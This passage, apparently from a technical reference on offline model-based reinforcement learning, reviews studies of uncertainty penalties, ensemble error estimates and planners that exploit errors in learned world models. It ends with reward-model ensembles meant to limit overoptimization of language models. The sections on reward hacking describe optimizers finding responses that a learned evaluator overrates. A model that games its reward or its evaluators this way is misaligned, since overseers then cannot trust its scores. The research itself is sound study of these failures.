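Some later methods stay pessimistic without estimating uncertainty. COMBO is a notable example because researchers from both MOPO and MOReL worked on it. According to He's survey, it trains the value network with an extra term that lowers the values of model-generated states and actions and raises those of recorded ones. The policy then has less reason to rely on generated data, however uncertain the model's predictions are. The survey describes avoiding uncertainty estimates as a key improvement because they can be inaccurate and hard to obtain.

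On Hopper's medium-expert data, COMBO scored 111.1, so it avoided MOPO's failure without using an uncertainty estimate. MOReL still scored higher than this successor on the random and medium-replay data, and about the same on the other two datasets. MOPO trailed both on all four. These comparisons include no method from 2025 or 2026, so they can't establish how MOReL and MOPO compare with current methods. The basic idea is still in use, since the method in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models* (2026) also subtracts a penalty based on estimated uncertainty.

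RAMBO, from 2022, changes the dynamics model itself. It trains the model to fit the recorded transitions and, at the same time, to make the current policy's predicted value low, by minimizing

λ · (predicted value of the policy) − (log-likelihood of the recorded transitions)

The second term dominates where data are plentiful and keeps the predictions accurate, but where there are no data, the first term pushes predictions towards bad outcomes. For the full-torque action, the model would move from predicting twelve metres per second towards predicting a fall.

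The first term acts even where there is no data, so it can in principle also counter a shared error. How well it does so depends on λ and on how much the network can change its prediction for full torque without worsening its fit to the recorded trotting.

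## Direct measurements: does the uncertainty estimate track the true error?

A policy's return tests an uncertainty estimate only indirectly, but a simulator allows a direct test. Researchers can take a state and an action, record the estimate, run the simulator for one step, and measure how far the model's prediction was from the simulator's outcome. Across thousands of such points, the error should rise and fall with the estimate.

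Two standard statistics measure how closely they do. The *Pearson correlation*, r, is the covariance of the two lists divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. The *Spearman correlation*, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it is 1 whenever a larger estimate always comes with a larger error, even if the relationship is curved. As a rough guide, a Spearman correlation of 0.8 means that the estimate puts a random pair of points in the right order about 80% of the time, 0.6 means about 71%, and 0 means 50%. (These figures are exact for data that are jointly normal after rescaling.)

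Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) used both statistics to compare six uncertainty estimators in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They give more weight to Spearman because outliers hardly affect it, and because the error that matters for the return may not be a linear function of the error they could measure. Neither statistic depends on the scale of the estimate, which is appropriate because researchers multiply the penalty by a tuned weight λ.

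### Six estimators from one ensemble

All six can be computed from the same ensemble of N probabilistic networks, so differences between them can't come from the models. Below, μᵢ is the mean that network i predicts, Σᵢ its covariance matrix, σᵢ² its variance for each predicted number, pᵢ its predicted distribution, and μ̄ the average of the means.

| Estimator | Formula | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
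| Largest learned variance | maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ‖ | MOPO |
| Largest pairwise difference | maxᵢ,ⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖ | MOReL |
| Ensemble variance | (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ²) − μ̄² | deep ensembles |
| Ensemble standard deviation | square root of the ensemble variance | deep ensembles |
| Log-likelihood variance | variance over i of log pᵢ(s′), with s′ drawn from one member | LOMPO, an offline method for images |
| Leave-one-out KL | KL(pᵢ ‖ p₋ᵢ), with i chosen at random | M2AC, an online method |

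The ensemble variance is the total variance from the first section, so it combines the variances the members predict, which MOPO uses, with the disagreement between their mean predictions, which MOReL uses. In the last row, p₋ᵢ is a single normal distribution fitted to all the members except i.

The last two estimators are fragile because they depend on the exact shape of each network's distribution. Suppose a sampled next state lies 0.1 away from a member's mean. If that member's standard deviation is 0.1, its log-likelihood is 0.5 below its peak, but if the standard deviation is 0.01, it is 50 below. A small change in one learned variance can outweigh any real disagreement about where the runner will be.

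### Other datasets, and plans that exploit the model

In their *transfer* test, Lu and colleagues trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their prediction errors on the other datasets for the same body. For example, they tested a model trained on random behaviour on transitions from an expert. This shows whether an estimator detects unfamiliar data, but the data come from policies that were not optimised for high returns under the model.

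In their second test, they sampled the points that such a search finds. They trained policies inside the learned models for 500 iterations, from four random seeds, without an uncertainty penalty. They called a policy exploitative if its predicted return was well above its true return, and let the five most exploitative policies generate rollouts in the model. At every step they recorded all six estimates. Then they loaded the imagined state and action into MuJoCo, ran it for one step, and took the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual next states.

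Reloading the state at every step isolates the error of each prediction. Even if the imagined runner has drifted into a posture that the real one would never have reached, the test measures only the error of the next prediction from that posture. Some imagined states may be physically impossible, but the simulator accepted nearly all of them, and Lu and colleagues clipped the most extreme values.

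The table gives the Spearman correlations, averaged over datasets from random to expert.

| Estimator | Half Cheetah, transfer | Half Cheetah, replay | Hopper, transfer | Hopper, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Largest pairwise difference | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Largest learned variance | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
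| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first four estimators track the error, even on rollouts from exploitative policies. This is the best direct evidence for the defence, because it shows that the estimates used by MOPO and MOReL help identify where a model is wrong. MOPO's estimate, the largest of several learned variances, ranked errors nearly as well as disagreement did. This is a little surprising, because training does not constrain a network's learned variance away from the data.

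But on Half Cheetah, all four estimators became less reliable once a policy had been optimised against the model. The ensemble standard deviation's rank correlation with the true error fell from 0.82 to 0.61, and its Pearson correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.52. Lu and colleagues call the replay results on Half Cheetah relatively poor and conclude that estimators still need to improve at detecting the errors that arise in offline learning. They don't explain why the correlations did not fall on Hopper.

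The last two estimators were close to useless on Half Cheetah. Lu and colleagues suggest that likelihoods are too sensitive for these models, and that the leave-one-out measure, designed for online learning with much less data, loses its value on large datasets. Both estimators came from published methods, so an estimator used successfully in one method may not track errors in another.

### Catching the largest errors

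A correlation gives every pair of points equal weight, but a few very large errors can make a planner fail. Lu and colleagues noticed that the error along a single imagined rollout tends to spike, and that the predictions often become accurate again afterwards. They therefore also evaluated each estimator as a spike detector, counting the largest 10%, 5% or 1% of errors as spikes.

They report two scores. The *area under the curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a random large-error step has a higher estimate than a random ordinary step. *Average precision* starts from the highest estimates and works down, and measures what share of the steps flagged so far really are large errors. For a random alarm, it equals the share of events in the data. These are the results for the ensemble standard deviation, averaged over both bodies:

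| Errors counted as large | AUC | Average precision | Average precision of a random alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Worst 5% | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Worst 1% | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Because the worst errors are rare, an AUC of 0.93 can still mean many false alarms. Of 1,000 steps, 10 are in the worst 1%, and on average each of those 10 has a lower uncertainty estimate than about 69 of the other 990. A MOReL-style threshold low enough to catch most of the worst errors would also cut off many accurate rollouts. A higher threshold would miss some of the worst errors, which a planner could then exploit.

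In the same experiment, Lu and colleagues tested whether the estimators measure distance from the data. For each imagined state and action, they found the nearest pair in the dataset and used the distance to it in place of the model's error. The ensemble standard deviation was worse at identifying the most distant 10% of points (AUC 0.79) than the worst 10% of errors (0.90), and it can be low even for points far from any in the dataset.

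A state's distance from the training data is not a reliable guide to the model's error there. In one Hopper rollout, Lu and colleagues found a stretch where the states were unlike the data but the predictions were accurate. A penalty on distance would have discouraged the planner from using them, and Lu and colleagues suggest that such states may be part of why model-based methods succeed. In another stretch of the same rollout, the states closely resembled the data but the predictions were wrong. A model can also be wrongly certain far from the data. Lu and colleagues mention *feature collapse*, in which a network represents very different inputs almost identically. If it represents full torque and an ordinary step this way, its predictions may look equally certain for both.

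### Ensemble size, rollout length and the penalty weight

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a larger ensemble would give better uncertainty estimates. MOPO generates transitions with five of its seven networks but calculates its penalty from all seven. Adding more networks improved the correlation with true error for some bodies, datasets and estimators and worsened it for others. Ensemble size also affects the scale of any estimator that takes a maximum, because each extra network is another chance of an extreme value, so a λ tuned for MOPO's penalty with five networks may be too large for ten. The ensemble standard deviation and variance changed least with ensemble size.

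Over 30,000 imagined rollouts per dataset, the median error grew with the number of steps on nearly every dataset, which is the usual reason for keeping rollouts short. But the error within a single rollout can fall again after a spike, so Lu and colleagues argue that longer rollouts are usable if the penalty is large enough at the spikes. They would penalize the bad steps and let the rollout continue, whereas MOReL would stop it.

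They tested this with a single setup on all 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. The setup used ten networks, the ensemble standard deviation and 20-step rollouts, and adjusted λ during training to keep the average penalty near 1. It scored 49.0 on average, compared with 34.2 for their own run of MOPO with its original settings.

An automated search for the best settings on each dataset raised the average to 65.2, close to the published averages for MOReL and COMBO. It selected rollouts of 5 to 47 steps and penalty weights of 0.21 to 39.08, while Yu and colleagues had mostly tried 1 and 5 for both. It selected the ensemble standard deviation or variance on nine datasets, MOPO's learned variance on three, and MOReL's pairwise difference on none.

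On Hopper's medium-expert dataset, MOPO had done worse than the same method without a penalty. It scored 24.9 there in Lu and colleagues' run, but 105.8 with 12 networks, rollouts of 43 steps and a penalty weight of 39, still using its own learned variance as the estimator. The original failure therefore came mostly from the settings, though the search changed three at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered most.

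The tuning also showed a limit of rank correlation. A planner subtracts the penalty from the reward, so the penalty's size matters as well as its rank. The ensemble standard deviation and variance rank errors almost identically, since the variance of each predicted number is the square of its standard deviation. But on Hopper the standard deviation performed well and the variance never did, while on Half Cheetah the variance brought significant gains. Squaring turns estimates of 0.1 and 2 into 0.01 and 4, which makes small penalties negligible and large ones prohibitive.

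The search for per-dataset settings needed returns from the real environment, as did the tuning in the 2020 papers. Lu and colleagues hope that better methods for evaluating a policy without deploying it will remove that need. Their single setup is closer to what a practitioner could do, although they too arrived at it after studying two of the three bodies in a simulator.

### How a good correlation can hide a bad choice

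Lu and colleagues trained their exploitative policies to maximize predicted reward without a penalty, so training did not favour errors with a low uncertainty estimate. A planner in MOPO maximizes r − λu, which steers it away from overrated plans with high uncertainty estimates and towards those with low ones. The replay test doesn't sample the points such a planner reaches.

The invented example below shows why this matters. It has ten plans, each with a predicted return, a true return, and an estimate u of how much the model overestimates the plan's return. The penalized return uses λ = 1.

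| Plan | Predicted return | True return | True error | Estimate u | Penalized return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| D | 11 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| E | 12 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| F | 13 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| G | 13 | 6 | 7 | 1.5 | 11.5 |
| H | 14 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 14 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| J | 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The uncertainty estimate exactly matches the true error for nine of the ten plans. Its Spearman correlation with the true error is 0.82, the same as the best transfer result on Half Cheetah, and its Pearson correlation is 0.85. The penalty changes the planner's choice from J, which earns 5, to G, which earns 6, but A would have earned 10.

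The planner picks G because G's estimate is wrong. Adding 1,000 more bad plans with exact estimates would raise the correlation to almost 1, but the planner would still pick G.

Conversely, suppose an estimator gave large but randomly ordered values to plans B to J and a small value to A. Its correlation with the error would be modest, but the planner would still choose correctly every time, because the order of the plans it rejects is irrelevant. An average correlation, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence about planning. The relevant quantity is the gap between error and estimate on the plans with the highest penalized returns. Measuring it would mean repeating the replay test with policies trained against the penalty.

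The test also counts every error in the predicted state equally, whatever its effect on the return. An estimator could rank harmless errors in a joint angle very well and still miss an error that makes the model predict a sprint when the agent would actually fall.

### World models, near the data and away from it

Lu and colleagues worked with short lists of joint angles and speeds. Estimating error from disagreement is harder for world models, which predict images or learned features of images. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) compared disagreement among five networks with their true error. The networks predicted how image features of a simulated cheetah change with its actions. They were trained from different initial weights, but all used the same fixed, pre-trained network to turn images into features.

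When the actions came from a policy trained for the task, disagreement among the five models ranked the errors fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.678 (95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, and its interval included zero. In a follow-up, Vakalis separately varied how far the starting situation and the later actions departed from the task policy's behaviour, and the correlation got worse as either departure grew.

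This result is awkward for the defence, since a penalty has to work where the planner leaves familiar behaviour. However, random actions are unfamiliar without being exploits, because they don't come from a search. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that the networks agreed where they were badly wrong, since correlation falls when the errors are all similar in size and there is little to rank.

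If disagreement is unreliable away from the data, a penalty could use distance from the data instead. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) take this approach in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that bootstrap ensembles do not necessarily capture the model's error, and they penalize the average distance to the nearest recorded points, measured in the model's learned features. They support the method only with returns, which are mixed on D4RL. It scored 1,269 against MOPO's 518 on Walker2d's medium data, but 574 against 1,063 on Hopper's medium-expert data.

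Vakalis compared the two signals directly with the true error. For the five cheetah networks, an equal mix of disagreement and distance ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone. Vakalis then applied the same formula, unchanged, to two other kinds of world model, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, with three training runs of each. LeWorldModel learns from video without any reward. The table gives the Spearman correlations with the true error.

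| World model | Disagreement | Equal mix | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

In both cases the mix did slightly worse than disagreement alone, and distance alone did much worse. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that distance and error are different things. It also shows that disagreement can be useful in world models. But these figures pool situations near the task policy's behaviour with situations far from it, so they don't show how well disagreement works in the distant situations. Vakalis tested only one fixed formula on one task, so other ways of using distance may still help.

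*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied rollouts in the type of world model that Dreamer uses. It found that ensemble disagreement captures local uncertainty but doesn't reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long rollout, a failure that one-step comparisons can miss. The rollouts tended to drift towards regions that the training data cover well, where disagreement shrinks even as the rollout departs further from the real environment.

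Suppose the real runner has fallen, but the imagined one stumbles and then drifts back into an ordinary trot. The ensemble members were trained on thousands of trotting steps, so they agree on what follows such a step, and their predictions are accurate. The imagined trajectory is still wrong because the real runner is no longer trotting. A replay test that reloads each imagined state would find accurate predictions and low uncertainty once the imagined trot resumes, and a penalty would lower the plan's score only for the stumble, if at all. Vakalis also saw predictions move towards the training data in the cheetah networks, but does not claim that the same mechanism caused the low correlations there.

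### Uncertainty and danger

Some planners use model uncertainty as a stand-in for danger, on the assumption that unpredictable places are hazardous. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested this assumption with a simulated robot that had to cross a ten-metre square while avoiding eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot sensed distances with a laser scanner and couldn't see the whole scene. At each step, the planner compared 50 candidate ten-step action sequences.

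The first experiment used no uncertainty penalty. An ensemble that averaged the predictions of three networks had a mean squared error of 0.898 over ten steps, compared with 1.176 for a single network of the same type and 1.470 for a single network without built-in physics. Yet the robot collided in 38% of episodes with the ensemble, compared with 18% and 14% with the two single networks, respectively. The order was the same in all four training runs.

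Good average accuracy thus did not produce good plans, which may happen when the planner depends on a few critical predictions. Wang gives no specific reason why the ensemble did so much worse. Averaging may partly explain it, because it can hide disagreement between the members. But the ensemble had only three members, and the result conflicts with many others in which ensembles improved planning.

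Wang then kept the model fixed and added a penalty on uncertainty. Collisions rose from 26% of 200 episodes with no penalty to 30% with a weight of 1 and 34% with a weight of 5. The increase from 52 to 68 collisions is less than two standard errors if the samples are independent. Wang used the same obstacle layouts each time, which could make the comparison more precise, but reports no test of this difference. The results are stronger evidence that the penalty did not reduce collisions than that it increased them.

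Wang's explanation is that disagreement was nearly unrelated to how close obstacles were, with a Pearson correlation of 0.108. Near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative (−0.06), because the model could predict an obstacle's motion well once the robot had observed it. By contrast, a penalty based on the predicted distance to obstacles cut collisions to 1%.

That correlation is with danger rather than the model's error, so it doesn't show whether the uncertainty estimate was accurate. A model can predict a collision with no uncertainty, in which case the uncertainty penalty should be zero. The planner should avoid the collision because it has a high cost, as Schneider's planner avoided dropping the pole. But Wang's planner scored sequences mainly by their final distance from the goal and had no separate cost for collisions.

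The study is also a small, single-author workshop paper on a toy navigation task, with four training runs per model. Wang limits the claim to partly observed settings with abrupt costs. The planner searches over 50 candidates, far fewer than the 2,500 PETS compares for each action, so the experiment shows little about how reliable an uncertainty estimate remains under a larger search, which is more likely to find its errors.

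## Experiments on search strength: what happens when the planner tries harder

A planner that compares more plans is more likely to find a good one, but also more likely to find one that the model badly overrates. Which effect is larger depends on the size of the model's errors, and an ensemble helps with only some of those errors.

### How selection inflates a shared error

The following calculation is this reference's own and comes from no paper. Suppose that every plan has a true return of 0, and that member i of an ensemble predicts

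c + eᵢ

for it. Here c is the shared error and eᵢ is the member's individual error. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and each plan has its own independent errors. The average of M members then has an error with variance 1 + 1/M. The planner picks the plan with the highest average prediction, and since that plan really returns 0, its whole predicted return is an overestimate. On average, the overestimate is √(1 + 1/M) times the expected largest value among as many standard normal draws as there are plans:

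| Plans compared | One model | Mean of five | Mean of infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.75 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 3.55 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 4.22 | 3.85 |

An ensemble of five models reduces the overestimate by about 23% at every search budget, and a larger ensemble could reduce it by at most 29%. A planner that searches 1,000 plans with five models overestimates by as much as one that searches 100 plans with a single model, so a tenfold larger search cancels the benefit of the ensemble.

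The ensemble also changes which errors the planner finds. With one model and 1,000 plans, the chosen plan's mean shared error is 2.29, half of its total error. With five models it rises to 2.96, because averaging the models cancels much of their individual errors and the planner's choice then depends more on the error they share.

The members' predictions differ here only through their individual errors, so their disagreement carries no information about the shared error, c. The spread is as likely to be small when c is 3 as when c is −3. A penalty on the spread would lower some plans' scores more than others, but the size of the reduction would be unrelated to c.

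*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a general form of this for language models that judge the quality of written answers. If every judge overrates long answers by one point, the scores are the same as if long answers really were one point better. The scores alone can't distinguish these cases, so detecting a shared error requires outside evidence or further assumptions. For a planner, the outside evidence is a trial in the real environment.

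They also bound how much the chosen answer is overrated, when the search picks the best of K candidates. Apart from a constant offset, the expected overestimate is at most

√(2v log K)

where v bounds the spread of the averaged error. The square root of a logarithm grows slowly, as the table shows, but it never stops growing. The bound extends to a search that adapts as it goes, provided that the errors stay as well-behaved given everything the search has already seen. The cross-entropy method may well violate this, since each round moves towards candidates that the model rated highly.

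### When a penalty works, and how search wears it down

A penalty can work when shared and individual errors grow together, because disagreement then shows where shared errors are likely to be large. Suppose the planner knows one familiar plan with a true return of 1, which every member predicts exactly. All other plans are unfamiliar. They return 0, and both kinds of error again have a standard deviation of 1. The planner subtracts λ times the standard deviation of the members' predictions. The table gives the chance that it wrongly picks an unfamiliar plan:

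| Unfamiliar plans | Five models, no penalty | Five models, λ = 3 | Five models, λ = 6 | Very large ensemble, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 4% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 100% | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 97% | 28% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 27% |

The penalty works well against a small search, even though it can't measure the error that the models share on any particular plan. But a penalty weight that works when the planner searches 10 plans fails when it searches 1,000. Five predictions give only a rough estimate of the spread, and for about 9% of unfamiliar plans the estimate is less than half the true value. A large search finds the plans that combine a low estimate with a high predicted return.

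Doubling λ allows a roughly tenfold larger search, but it can also make the planner reject good plans. With λ = 6, the penalty on a typical unfamiliar plan is about 5.6, so the planner would usually reject one whose true return was 5. A λ tuned at one search budget therefore may not suit another.

### A longer search can lose a plan that works

Several recent experiments vary the planner's search budget in world models that predict image features. The planner receives a picture of the goal and searches for actions that minimize the *predicted cost*, which is the distance between the predicted features and those of the goal picture. A low predicted cost therefore corresponds to a high predicted return.

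Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, ran the cross-entropy method on learned dynamics models and executed its current plan in the simulator after every iteration. Each iteration sampled 300 action sequences and kept the best 30. One test was the Wall task, in which an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. With the DINO-WM model, the plan succeeded on 56% of 148 Wall problems after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the true cost rose after iteration 11.

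Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails to when executed. The term comes from adversarial images, which are altered so that a classifier confidently mislabels them. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that its final plan fails, out of those it solved at some iteration. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI (model predictive path integral control), which, like the cross-entropy method (CEM), improves a plan by repeated sampling. The table gives the adversarial rate, with the counts in brackets. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

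| Task | World model | With CEM | With MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| PushT | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| PushT | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
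| PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

The rate varies too much to support a general rule about longer searches. It can also overstate the harm, because a problem counts as solved if any of the planner's 30 plans happened to succeed, and a plan close to the threshold for success can fail after a tiny change. For example, with LeWM on Cube the rate was 16%, but overall success fell only from 68% at its best to 64%. The collapse on Wall is much too large to explain this way. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a successful plan with the failing plan that replaced it (61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube), the model gave the failing plan the lower cost.

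Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a fault in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the recorded images but one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out data looked normal. The planner exploited the contradiction with actions that were too large. When they corrected the positions and trained the model further, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%.

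Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped less. The adversarial rate fell to 37% on Wall but stayed at 16% on Cube, where the planner had found misleading combinations of ordinary actions. On problems that the search had already solved, the predicted cost and the distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example were both barely better than chance at separating later failures from successes.

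### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Tian and colleagues propose a *round-trip check*, which tests whether a plan is consistent with the model's prediction. They train a small network g on recorded data to infer the action taken between two successive states. The planner then applies g to the predicted states and penalizes any mismatch between the inferred and planned actions.

Their world models predict one state for every block of five actions. Many different blocks lead to the same next state, so g can't recover the individual actions. Where motions simply add up, as on Wall, it can recover their sum. The check therefore adds to the predicted cost a weighted average, over the blocks of the plan, of

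‖g(predicted state before the block, predicted state after it) − sum of the planned actions‖²

This check needs only one world model. It compares the plan with that model's prediction, rather than estimating uncertainty by comparing the predictions of an ensemble. It can therefore catch some errors that all members of an ensemble would share, though g is trained on the same recordings and may be affected by their faults.

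The next table gives success rates for the cross-entropy method, without and with the check, at three search budgets.

| Candidates × iterations | Wall | Wall, check | Cube | Cube, check | TwoRoom | TwoRoom, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 30 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| 900 × 30 | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| 300 × 60 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

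The check helped at every budget, but on Wall, success with the check still fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the number of iterations doubled. That drop is about two standard errors if we treat the runs as independent, so it may be partly chance. Using more candidates per iteration did not cause a similar drop.

Where the adversarial rate was already low, the check did not help significantly and sometimes seemed to do harm. Success fell from 0.67 to 0.52 with JEPA-WM on PushT and from 1.00 to 0.92 with DINO-WM on PointMaze. Tian and colleagues recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and omitting the check if the rate is low.

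Tian and colleagues also tested one ensemble on Wall, combining the released predictor with four retrained ones and penalizing their disagreement. Success reached 0.61, compared with 0.39 for the plain planner, 0.56 for the plain planner stopped at its best iteration, and 0.76 for the round-trip check. The disagreement penalty thus removed part of the exploitation, though averaging may account for some of the gain, since they report no result for the five predictors without the penalty. The retrained predictors presumably learned from the same contradictory positions, which would limit what their disagreement could reveal. They report results for the ensemble at only one search budget.

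### Too little search, or the wrong score

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) separate the two causes by using the planner's own cost function to score a plan known to work. If this plan has a lower cost than every candidate the planner tried, they call the failure a *search failure*, because the planner would have chosen the working plan if it had tried it. Otherwise, it is a *scoring failure*, in which the model ranks at least one candidate the planner tried as high as the working plan or higher.

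In PushT, where a disc pushes a T-shaped block to a target position, 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM were search failures. On Wall, 19 of 25 failures were search failures. In Metaworld, a set of tasks for a robot arm, all 67 failures with DINO-WM and all 85 with JEPA-WM were scoring failures. All 25 failures in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, were also scoring failures.

The Metaworld failures came from the model's predictions, not from the way the cost measures distance to the goal. When Jia and colleagues applied the same cost to the simulator's images, it was higher for a failed plan than for a successful one 94% of the time, compared with 54% when they applied it to the model's predictions. The model predicted a cost of 0.58 for a known solution, whose true cost was 0, and only 0.32 for the plans that the planner chose.

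Jia and colleagues predicted that a larger search would help with search failures but do little for scoring failures. They tested this with four times as many candidates. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Tasks | World model | Standard search | Four times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (96) | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT (96) | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld (112) | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
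| Metaworld (112) | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The Metaworld changes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21 for the gain with JEPA-WM). The larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 Metaworld tasks, but these reductions were almost uncorrelated with changes in the true cost (−0.10 and −0.02 for the two models). On PushT the correlations were 0.51 and 0.24.

Jia and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on Metaworld. They took a fixed set of 30 short action sequences from demonstrations and varied only how many of them the model could choose from. Choosing from more sequences raised success from 47% to 63% on the tasks where DINO-WM ranked them best, but lowered it from 42% to 32% on the tasks where it ranked them worst. They did this analysis after seeing the results, but it directly shows that choosing from more candidates can do harm when the ranking is bad.

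They also degraded the world models on PushT by storing their weights less precisely. With DINO-WM, the share of scoring failures on 32 development tasks rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 91% at 4 bits. The task and the planner stayed the same, so whether more search is worthwhile depends on the model as well as the task. When the model ranks plans poorly, a planner may do better by ignoring the ranking. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, averaging the 30 nearest demonstrated action sequences solved 127, while using a model to choose among the same 30 solved at most 87.

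On Wall, Tian and colleagues found plans that exploit the model, while Jia and colleagues found mostly search failures. These results may not conflict, because Jia and colleagues used a different DINO-WM checkpoint, from the JEPA-WM study, and the two papers' labels can overlap. For example, a search may replace a working plan with a failing one that scores better on the planning objective, and miss another working plan that scores better than both. Tian and colleagues would count this as an adversarial plan, and Jia and colleagues as a search failure.

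Zhang and Li's *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) gives the strongest evidence that more search usually helps when the initial search is very small. They compared 5 rounds of 64 candidates with 30 rounds of 300, for two world models on three tasks. The larger search improved the success rate of a single plan in all six cases. With JEPA-WM, success rose from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. Because they compared only two budgets, their results can't show whether success peaked between them, as it did at iteration 11 for Tian and colleagues.

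After the large search, choosing among the final candidates by the model's ranking worked about as well as choosing at random. On PointMaze, the top-ranked candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time and a randomly chosen one 76.9%. The search had already discarded the plans that the model could distinguish, leaving near-copies. The ranking had guided the search to those plans, so it can still help a planner even when it doesn't improve the final choice.

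The amount of search a planner needs varies greatly. *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026) found that the smallest search budget that preserved success was 3.3% of the full budget for a model called INTACT on Cube, but 80% for LeWM on Reacher. Tian and colleagues also tested LeWM on Reacher, and saw the final plan fail on 47% of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved. If the set-ups are comparable, the planner in this case needs a long search to find solutions but loses many of them by continuing.

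### Few experiments combine an ensemble with a growing search

None of these papers varies the search budget for a planner with an ensemble. Jia and colleagues, like Zhang and Li, base their main results on single models, and Tian and colleagues tested their ensemble at one budget. The older work offers partial substitutes for such an experiment, as ME-TRPO's one-model run and MOReL's learning curves both follow a policy through many updates. Lu and colleagues measured correlations for policies that exploit the model, but did not measure how those correlations changed as the search grew stronger.

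No one has yet tested several search budgets in combination with several ensemble sizes and penalty weights, recording the model's error and the ensemble's disagreement on each chosen plan. This experiment would take little compute in the MuJoCo tasks. The closest existing measurements come from a different kind of learned model.

### The nearest measured case: ensembles of reward models

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score highly under a *reward model*, a network trained on human preferences to score written responses. This resembles planning in a learned dynamics model because an optimizer searches for options that a learned score rates too highly. But a reward model scores a finished response in one pass, so errors cannot build up over a rollout. The main experiments date from 2023 and used models that are small by present standards.

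In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, in some experiments after reversing 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the initial weights of their final layer and the order of the training data. They compared three ways of combining the members' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The third is an uncertainty penalty like those in offline reinforcement learning.

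The first experiments used *best-of-n* search, in which the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one, with n up to 12,500. All three kinds of ensemble improved the final true reward over single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell as n grew under plain averaging, but not under the lowest score or the variance penalty.

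Coste and colleagues also tested stronger optimization by training the language model for 3,000 steps with PPO, the model-free method that appeared earlier as a baseline for PETS. The two cautious scores reduced the decline in true reward but no longer prevented it. Adding a small penalty for drifting away from the original language model did prevent it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times larger, and that larger penalty noticeably reduced performance.

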